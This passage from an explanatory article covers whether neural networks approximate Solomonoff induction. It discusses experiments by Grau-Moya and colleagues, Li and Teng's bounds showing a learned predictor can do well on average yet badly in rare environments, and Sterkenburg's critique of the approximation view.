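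Larger networks generally predicted better. All of them beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that had produced the sequences, though the networks never saw those programs. When trained on data from random context trees, the largest transformer and LSTM matched context tree weighting, which is optimal for such data. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

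### Good on average, bad in rare cases

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much a small training error can worsen predictions. Let η be a learned predictor's average extra log loss, in bits, over a whole sequence, compared with the ideal mixture. Averaged over all environments with the mixture's own weights, the predictor's extra squared error is at most 0.69η. But in a single environment with weight w, it can be on the order of η/w.

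To show this, Li and Teng take a deterministic sequence whose opening has probability q under the mixture. They alter the predictor so that, after this opening, it gives probability 1/2 to each bit for the next N steps of the sequence. Under the mixture, the opening occurs with probability q, so the change costs at most qN bits on average. With N = η/q, the predictor stays within its allowance. In the environment that produces this sequence, though, all N bad predictions occur, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. The table shows the result for η = 0.01 when q equals the environment's weight:

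| Weight of the environment | Ideal mixture's total squared error, at most | Error from the altered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 5 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | 5,242 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 20.8 | About 5.4 million |

A learned predictor can therefore do well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models score well on broad benchmarks but poorly on some unusual tasks. They also show that if an important family of tasks gets a share λ of the training data, the average extra error on it is at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before.

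When the mixture is universal, these bounds can apply to a computable predictor only over a limited number of steps. If η stayed bounded, Li and Teng's bound would make the predictor's total error finite on every computable sequence. The predictor would then learn every such sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. So the gap between any trained network and the universal mixture must grow without limit, however small it is over the lengths used in training.

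### Does the ideal explain why these systems work?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) takes the same view.

Sterkenburg doubts that describing a network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction explains anything. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and resource limits under which it counts as such an approximation, so the description rules out no computable predictor. The theory also doesn't single out one of the many universal machines or show which approximations are better in the short run.

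Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Neth posed for supporters of Solomonoff induction. Supporters point to computable approximations when critics object that the ideal is noncomputable, and they reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that predictors based on different machines agree in the long run. But computable approximations need not agree even in the long run, so supporters can't rely on both replies.

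Sterkenburg's example is a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting, but sees no gain in treating this measure of simplicity as a stand-in for a universal one. Every computable learner is biased toward some patterns over others, and it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit a given learner.

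Grau-Moya and colleagues partly escape this criticism because they fix a machine and resource limits before training. Experiments can then test whether a network comes close to that particular mixture and whether what it has learned carries over to other tasks. But the results depend on the chosen mixture and how well it fits the tasks. Li and Teng's main bounds hold for any countable mixture, whether or not it is universal. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that books, code and online conversations suit human tasks better than the output of random programs does. They propose mixing the two kinds of data, and researchers can test whether this improves a model even if they haven't settled what the model approximates.
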